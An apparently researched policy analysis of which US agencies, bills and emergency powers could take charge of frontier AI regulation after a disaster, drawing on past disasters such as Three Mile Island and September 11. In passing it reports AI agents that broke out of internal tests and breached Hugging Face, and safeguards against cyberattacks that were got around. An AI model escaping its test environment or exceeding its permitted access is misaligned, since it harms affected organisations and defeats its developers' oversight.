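On November 3, Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the poll asked about the two together, and many voters object to data centers because of electricity prices or effects on their neighborhood. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many want a regulator for frontier models.

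Democrats have not agreed on which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a special panel that could work across the existing ones. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the race for Democratic leader on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

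Earlier disasters suggest that the existing committees would likely keep most of their power, as they did after September 11 and Deepwater Horizon. A House select committee overruled them in 2002, but only on the homeland security bill, which the president wanted. An AI committee in 2027 would face many competing bills, which would give power to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new agency.

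More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican. The caucus lets them cooperate without giving up jurisdiction. It plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and inform Congress's response, but as an informal group it can't approve legislation.

Divided government alone does not make a law unlikely. Six of the eight statutes in the sample of 13 disasters passed when the president's party did not control both chambers, including those after September 11, Enron and the 737 MAX crashes. The main Deepwater Horizon bill failed even though Democrats held the presidency, the House and the Senate.

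Trump opposes measures that he thinks would slow the AI industry, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. In 2027, that would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted to override. A bill he was willing to sign would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four Republicans.

Supporters of regulation also disagree among themselves. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that legislators had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether federal rules should override state laws. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan safety bill, and her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes, one of which would let states keep stricter laws.

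There is a reasonable case for optimism about a federal deal. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had made one more likely than a year earlier. Companies may prefer one federal law to many different state laws. Republicans have also supported some AI-related measures. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections against higher electricity costs from data centers, and leaders of both parties in the House backed limits on chip exports to China. But those measures have clearer opponents and beneficiaries than a new power to stop a model's release, and they don't require Congress to decide who should hold that power.

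### Where 2026 fits in the record

None of the five outcomes had clearly occurred by early December. Congress had created no independent regulator, and the companies had founded no inspection body. The Force is part of the executive branch, but it is temporary and mainly advisory, so it resembles an investigative commission more than a new agency. The closest match is an empowered existing agency, since the intelligence director and the Pentagon's technology chief have new tasks, though neither has gained legal power over AI companies. If the Force reported in February, dissolved and left nothing behind, the outcome would be "no lasting change".

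Among the past cases, the response most resembles the first months after September 11, when President Bush created the Office of Homeland Security under Tom Ridge. Both presidents named a coordinator who reported to the White House, did so without waiting for Congress, and preferred this to creating a new agency.

Clayton has some advantages over Ridge. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director, he already runs an agency, and one of his vice chairs leads an agency that can sue companies. But his office has been cutting staff since 2025, and he needs cooperation from companies as well as other departments. Bush gave up on Ridge's office within months, but he was under pressure from a catastrophic attack and a rival bill in Congress.

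The incidents of 2026 put much less pressure on Trump. No one is known to have died, and he could respond with a voluntary accord and a panel with four months to report. Three Mile Island also did little physical harm, but it frightened people nearby for days. The visa applications became public about two months after the last one, when there was no longer any emergency. A president who resists regulation after a series of contained incidents might give way after one that frightens the whole country, as Bush gave way after 9/11.

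The response is also hard to attribute to the incidents alone. The FTC inquiry had begun earlier, data centers were an election issue, and the dispute over Nvidia's chip sales to China drew much of Congress's attention in November. Trump's choice of leaders for the response is somewhat better evidence of who would take control after a disaster. He turned first to intelligence and defense officials and might do so again in an emergency, though a different president might choose others.

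Smaller incidents can still affect the response to a larger one, because they lead officials to prepare plans. By February the government may have a reporting process for AI incidents and a set of recommendations from the Force, and Congress will have several bills. If a disaster followed, officials would probably start with these, as Congress did in 1958 with an existing plan for an aviation agency.

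## Which United States agencies could take charge of frontier AI

No federal law gives an agency the job of approving AI models or requires companies to submit them for testing before release. Several agencies could still claim the lead after a disaster. Some have legal power over companies, others have staff who can test models, and the intelligence director has the president's backing. The Commerce Department came closest to acting as a regulator in June 2026, when it used export-control law to force two Anthropic models offline.

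### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for examining new models. Commerce had only a consulting role.

The system uses classified benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The system also includes a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

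According to the order's text in the Federal Register, nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A president would need a statute to create a general licensing system anyway. The clause also does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several weaknesses in the order. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find a dangerous ability. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for its main task, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI can find. Storing sensitive details about models on government systems could attract hackers.

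The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

### Commerce's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main center for testing AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or require the center to publish its results.

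CAISI has $10 million a year, no permanent director and no statute of its own. It can't demand a model, fine a company or delay a release, and a company could stop cooperating without breaking a law.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have made CAISI permanent, protecting it from a commerce secretary who wanted to close it. Its duties would have included evaluating American and foreign AI systems and writing voluntary standards, but the section on the center gave it no power to block a model. Senator Mark Warner has separately proposed a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring.

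OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center has enough staff and equipment. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. The center would also get faster hiring, access to classified computers, and the power to certify private firms that assess AI companies.

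But CAISI would only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release it without penalty.

Khan (2026) focuses on this weakness in a critique of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. The blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do that quickly, while the federal tests would take years to develop, leaving a period with neither state laws nor federal tests. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block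 or reverse a release that failed its tests.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator without a veto, but there is a better argument for its position. An agency that had a veto but was too small to review every model might hold up safe ones or approve everything. The blueprint would also require companies to publish the evaluator's findings and explain how they responded. That would embarrass a company that ignored a warning but would not protect anyone from the model in the meantime.

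### Commerce's export controls

The department's other AI power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls technology exports. Most of its work on AI has concerned chips. On June 12 Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

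According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

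The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a 2018 law that lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule meant to keep items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to require a license for every foreign person. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

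An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether Commerce could have treated the models' outputs as the exports instead. But the letter targeted the models and did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would reveal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the public could not check the government's reasoning at the time because the government had not published the order.

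Commerce's position has some merit. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The letter can also be read narrowly, as a response to dangerous cyber abilities rather than a claim to control all AI models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the department withdrew the restrictions within three weeks.

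The episode shows that Commerce can act faster than any other department, even without clear legal authority. The tool is also imprecise, since a rule about foreigners shut out Americans too. A company might find it harder to comply quietly if its model were already running hospitals or banks.

On the same day that Commerce eased the restrictions on Anthropic, another developer agreed to limit the first release of its new models at the government's request, though it had received no public order. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other companies may treat a request from Commerce much like a command.

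The Commerce Department also promotes American business, which could weaken its claim to be a safety regulator. The government separated promotion from safety regulation in nuclear power in 1974 and tried to do the same in offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon. The department's handling of chip exports has made critics more suspicious. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues.

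### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would give the Commerce Department clear power to stop a model. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and create an under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary.

The duties depend on the developer's size. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need assessments by an independent organization that the under secretary had licensed. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

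The secretary could then issue an emergency order in two stages:

1. A provisional order would suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model for up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close.
2. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings. The secretary could renew it any number of times, with new findings each time.

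The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

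A company could ask for a hearing within ten days, but until the final order was issued, it could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Courts would therefore have little chance to stop a mistaken or politically motivated order in its first weeks. The president can fire the secretary, so in practice the president would have a large say.

In return, the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one to Anthropic would be unenforceable if it rested mainly on such a risk, although Commerce might defend it on another ground, such as foreign espionage. The provision would settle which department was in charge more firmly than any other pending bill, and the agencies that lost out would have reason to oppose it.

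### The NSA and the Pentagon

The NSA has classified computers and long experience of finding weaknesses in software, and its AI Security Center already works with industry. The agency's budget and staff numbers are secret. Under the June order, its director decides which models are covered, but the agency has no power to make a company hand over a model. It also has less experience with biological risks than with cyberattacks, and it conducted secret surveillance after September 11.

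The Pentagon influences AI companies mainly as a large customer. In December 2025, Congress told it to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, which must report by January 31, 2027. But the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) limits the committee mostly to the military's own use of AI and to threats from adversaries, and its authority ends in December 2027.

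The American AI Security Act would make the NSA's reviews compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or after changing them substantially. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

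The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that a company could generally release its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. That would amount to a veto, but the company could also release the model if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would also allow release after a missed deadline, though this would matter less at an agency as large as the NSA.

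Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a good reason to involve the NSA, especially for weapons, where testers need secret information to recognize a dangerous answer. Whether an intelligence agency should also decide what companies may sell is a separate question, and splitting the work with Commerce looks like an attempt to avoid giving the NSA that power.

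### Homeland Security and CISA

CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, has a 2026 budget of about $2.6 billion, roughly 260 times CAISI's. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $77 million more for 2027, including over $60 million to fill critical posts. CISA needs to fill these posts because it lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

CISA's orders bind civilian federal agencies, not private companies. It inspected high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that program lapse in 2023. Khan also notes that the government still had not settled on a definition of the serious cyber incidents that companies must report under a 2022 law. An AI law with vague terms could take as long to put into effect.

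The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security a much stronger power. After consulting Commerce and the intelligence agencies, it could order a company to slow its system down or turn it off. Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would also have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

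The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where a company offered the system to others, it earned at least $500 million the previous year. An incident would count only if it happened outside structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and one of the models was unreleased. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a newly released model has not yet earned any.

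### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons and have powerful classified computers. The department's nuclear weapons agency spends more than $20 billion a year. Since 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models, with the company's agreement, to see whether they reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge.

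The Energy Department's legal power over AI is narrow. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret, even if a private person works it out. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The department might use the same law against a model that could explain how to build a bomb, but not against one that attacked computers. The June order does not give the department a named role.

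The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a program in the Department of Energy to assess advanced AI systems. Companies could not release such a system without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. They would not have to achieve a particular result, so a model with alarming results could still go on sale. In September 2026 the senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

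The Department of Energy has the best combination of computers and weapons scientists of any candidate. But it has little experience regulating software companies, and its AI plans have centered on using the technology for research and building data centers for it.

### The Treasury, the FTC and the intelligence director

The Treasury leads the June order's clearinghouse, which is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It can also impose sanctions, and it chairs the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, so it could help keep an AI company out of foreign hands. But it has no established staff for testing models and no power over what an American company releases. It would have a larger role if the disaster struck the banking system.

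The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose inquiry into AI companies was under way before the breach became public, already has legal power over nearly all of them. It can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. In some cases it can also remove a model from use, as it did in a 2021 settlement that made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from customers' pictures. But it generally acts after harm or deception, has to prove its case if a company resists, and can't require a test before release. It had a budget of about $425 million in 2024 and fewer than 1,400 employees to cover most of the economy.

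The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has the most visible role but the least legal power over companies. He chairs the temporary Super Intelligence Force, but his permanent office coordinates intelligence agencies and has been losing staff. A presidential memorandum in June asked him, the NSA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department to help industry protect data centers and AI technology. This work also depends on companies' cooperation.

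### A new agency, and where the bills stand

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed a new federal AI regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until the regulator is running. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency as part of a similar plan.

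| Bill | Who would gain power | Could it stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security | Yes, after a serious incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce and the NSA | Yes, before release, unless the review runs late | In two House committees |
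| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy | Only if the company refuses to take part | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet-level agency | Yes, through a pause and a permanent ban | Introduced in both chambers in September |

None of these bills had become law, and all will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent that bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced. Lieu hopes to pass his before January. If he fails, he will have more influence over the next attempt, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November.

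Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. She published a summary on November 19 but has not yet published the text. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill in the Senate in September. Thune was then majority leader and could decide which bills reached a vote.

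The House sends each bill to the committees that oversee its subject, and those committees usually oversee the agency that the bill would strengthen. The homeland security committee has the bill for Homeland Security, and the intelligence committee shares the one for the NSA. After a disaster, which committee moved first might affect which agency took charge as much as the agencies' merits. No committee already oversees an independent AI commission, and none of the five bills would create such a commission.

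### Emergency powers without a new law

If Congress had not acted, a president who wanted to do more than request cooperation would probably look first at the Defense Production Act of 1950. It has three parts that could apply to AI:

- **Information.** The government can use reports, subpoenas and inspections to learn about industries that matter to national defense.
- **Priorities and allocation.** The president can make companies fill government orders first, and can direct how they distribute materials, services and facilities.
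- **Voluntary agreements.** Competitors can cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law, which normally limits deals between them.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety used the Defense Production Act to require safety reports from AI developers. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule the following year but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. Critics said Congress had meant the act to help the government obtain supplies, and that safety reports had little to do with production. Supporters replied that the government had long used the act to survey defense industries, and needed to know whether AI products were reliable as well as how many there were. No court ruled on whether the act allowed the reporting requirement.

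Using the Defense Production Act to stop a model would be harder to defend. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and its wording on allocation is broad, so a president could argue that it lets him set conditions on how companies use their data centers. But it restricts his control over goods in the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defense. Advanced chips might meet that test, but a model probably would not, because a company can copy it at almost no cost.

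The act is better suited to making a company supply something. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic lift its limits on military uses of its models, but he did not carry out the threat. A president who wanted fewer safeguards could therefore also use the act.

The part on voluntary agreements has received less attention but may be more useful. AI companies that wanted to slow down together after a disaster might fear a lawsuit for conspiring to limit competition. A supervised agreement could reduce that risk, but companies would have to be willing to join, and it would not bind those that stayed out.

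Congress must renew most of the act every few years, so it could explicitly include or exclude AI at the next renewal.

A president could also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. That could cut off foreign customers but would not clearly cover an American company's domestic sales. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorize Trump's tariffs, a sign that judges will not always accept a broad reading of emergency powers. Sanders has called for treating AI development as a national emergency, according to the Associated Press, but declaring one would give the president only the powers that existing statutes attach to it.

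A final ruling on most of these arguments would take months. In the first days after a disaster, a company would have to decide whether to obey an order that might later prove unlawful. Anthropic complied with such an order in June, on the day it received it.

### The agencies compared

| Agency | Power over AI companies now | Power under pending bills | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: CAISI | None; tests models that companies share | Commerce would oversee audits and assessments of large developers | Small budget and no statute |
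| Commerce: export-control bureau | Can require licenses for foreign access, though its legal basis for AI models is disputed | The commerce secretary could suspend a model for an imminent catastrophic risk | Rules designed for exports; Commerce also promotes industry |
| NSA and Pentagon | Influence as a customer; the NSA decides which models the voluntary system covers | NSA reviews before release, with recommendations that usually bind | Secrecy and the history of surveillance |
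| Homeland Security and CISA | Little; CISA's directives bind federal agencies | Could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Staff losses and competing missions |
| Energy Department | Control of nuclear weapons information | Compulsory assessments, without a duty to pass | Little experience of regulating software |
| Treasury | Sanctions and reviews of foreign investment | None in the bills above | No established staff for testing models |
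| FTC | Can demand documents, sue, and have models deleted in some cases | None in the bills above | Acts mainly after harm, with few technical staff |
| Director of national intelligence | None; coordinates and advises the president | A consulting role for intelligence officials | No legal authority over companies and a shrinking office |
| New agency | Does not exist | Would set rules and a model review process before advanced development could resume | Needs a statute, money and staff, and probably Trump's signature |

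## How an AI incident would differ from the past disasters

In all eight American disasters that ended with a stronger existing agency, the agency already had legal authority over the industry or the kind of emergency involved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the reactors at Three Mile Island, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, and the Coast Guard had regulated tankers long before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. No agency has that kind of authority over frontier AI.

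Frontier AI has no dedicated regulator, so in this respect an AI disaster would look more like the Grand Canyon collision or September 11. Several offices shared responsibility for the airspace in 1956 and for domestic security in 2001, and both times Congress created a new executive-branch body. But several agencies also shared responsibility for banks in 2008, and the Federal Reserve probably gained the most power after that crisis. The lack of a dedicated regulator makes a new body more likely than the base rate implies, but far from certain.

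The lack of an AI regulator would also change who takes the blame. After Deepwater Horizon, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar could answer critics by breaking up the Minerals Management Service. After an AI disaster, there would be no such agency to break up, and voters would probably blame the companies and the president. The president would then want to put someone visibly in charge within days.

### A technology that the military wants

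The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have a large stake in AI, but they had no great stake in who regulated drilling rigs, chemical plants and company accounts, which had little military value. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said the office's aim was "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* noted in March that the military was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude to select targets in the war with Iran.

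This makes the aftermath of September 11 a better guide than the aftermath of an oil spill. It favors the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and the intelligence director over an independent regulator, which would need access to models the military uses and might forbid one the military wants. It could also lead to no lasting change. According to a commentary in Just Security, a slowdown after an incident could let China overtake the United States, and a president who disliked regulation could make the same argument even after a disaster.

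A technology's military value does not always lead to military control. In 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Japan, Congress took nuclear technology away from the army and gave it to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But the commission also built nuclear weapons.

### Software that people can copy

When the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987, nobody could move the reactors. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, according to Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), which relays an Axios report on the AI companies' crisis planning. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

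If the disaster involved a model on a company's own computers, a body like the NRC could license such models. If it involved a downloaded model, new rules for American developers would come too late to prevent its use. Officials would then focus on what they could still act on, such as chips, vulnerable networks and the attackers. That would favor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI.

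Some researchers have proposed controlling chips as governments control uranium, because only a few suppliers make the advanced ones. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to releasing a finished model. A "kill switch" for advanced AI has support in both parties and from some companies, but *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (PJ Media, 2026) reports that experts doubt anyone could turn off every system.

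### Harm that is hard to see or trace

An AI failure may be harder to notice than a burning rig or a crashed airliner, even for the company responsible. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) says that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out in the same commentary that incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden. An organization using AI may also decline to say whether it was involved. Futurism reports that after a US strike on an Iranian school killed more than 160 people, the military would not say whether AI had helped plan the strike.

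The closest case in the sample to a hidden AI harm is Enron, whose collapse led Congress to create a body to inspect auditors. Lasting change is therefore less likely while harm stays hidden, and new reporting or audit duties are more likely once it comes out. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require companies to disclose significant risks and incidents.

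A more detailed plan borrows from nuclear power, aviation and biological research. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, divides the work into three phases:

1. **Before release.** The developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument.
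2. **After an incident.** The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary.
3. **Afterward.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model, and can require all relevant developers to improve their security.

If a developer claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and an amateur then used the model to do so, the developer would have to report it even if it caused no damage. Defining incidents this way would cover near misses, as aviation and nuclear reporting do.

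Ortega's plan has one agency both investigate incidents and write the rules, jobs that aviation splits between the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. A single agency could act faster, but it would sometimes have to investigate the failure of its own earlier rules. The plan also applies only to publicly released models, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, though Ortega notes that developers could write the same kind of case for internal models.

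An existing agency might also gain influence through the courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges could treat the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI standards as evidence of what a careful company should do. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found the tugboat's owner negligent because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A company that ignored the AI standards could face damages even if Congress had not made them compulsory. But a victim would first have to show which model caused the harm.

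### Congress and the pace of AI

The main statutes in the sample took a median of 19 months to pass. The delay mattered less for reactors, because the plants running in 1979 were still running when the reforms took effect. AI companies replace their models much faster. Ortega notes that OpenAI's risk ratings for its leading models rose from low to medium for both cyberattacks and weapons within about seven months in 2024 and 2025. According to CNAS, the models that companies used internally in early 2026 were about two months ahead of their released models.

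Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The European Union's 2024 law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, is 10^26. Politics probably explains part of the gap, but a threshold that covered only the largest models in 2024 would cover many more by 2026.

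The pace of AI makes action under existing powers more likely, because a president or an agency can act while Congress is still holding hearings. It also favors laws that give an agency broad powers rather than set detailed rules. A second disaster could occur before Congress had responded to the first, as happened when aircraft collided again in 1958. Many industry insiders told Axios in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, though OpenAI said it did not treat such scenarios as inevitable.

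### Companies with the money and the experts

The utilities that founded INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could lend inspectors to one another without helping a rival. But a handful of AI companies are competing for the same customers. Technical expertise also remains concentrated in these companies while the government is "playing catch-up", as CNAS (2025) put it. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which found that its Mythos model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold the model and chose the companies that would help fix the flaws.

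These companies also have unusual reasons to resist a pause. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. With commitments that large, these companies resemble the large banks of 2008, whose sudden failure would have harmed the rest of the economy.

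AI companies also ask for some rules. Axios, as quoted by PJ Media, reports that executives see no chance of regulation now but want to shape the law Washington would pass after a catastrophe. All this makes an industry self-regulator more likely, and a strict independent regulator less likely, than after most of the disasters in the sample.

A self-regulator for AI might not work as well as INPO. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) credits INPO's success partly to peer pressure and the constant threat of regulation, and both may be weaker for AI companies. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an adviser to INPO recommends peer review for AI but expects companies to hold back key employees and trade secrets. He also thinks the government may have lost its ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president.

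Trout proposes making developers legally responsible for catastrophic losses up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have reason to inspect the companies and press for safer practices. This could replace some of the missing pressure, but Congress would have to pass it, and Trout does not regard it as a full substitute for regulation.

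### Many small incidents

Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon each began on a single day, but so far AI has produced a series of smaller failures. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, compares these failures to the warnings that reached the government before September 11, such as an FBI memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools. She wants a weekly council of AI companies and security officials to send its assessment to one senior White House official, who could order tests or convene an emergency response. The council would need no new agency or statute.

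Small incidents can accumulate, as the air collisions did in the 1950s, or pass with little effect. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that several earlier American reactor accidents drew far less attention, though some killed people. Three Mile Island stood out in 1979 partly because of luck. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before, and the accident took up 40% of the evening news in its first week.

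A run of incidents can also mislead. Freedom Bunker reports that several of the 2026 breaches at different companies began in tests run by one contractor, Irregular, whose test environments had internet access. The companies disclosed the breaches one at a time over seven weeks, so one mistake looked like a series of separate escapes. If voters learned to discount such reports, lasting change would become less likely. If officials used the reports to prepare, the agencies that already collect them would be better placed to take charge later.

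### A cyberattack and a laboratory accident

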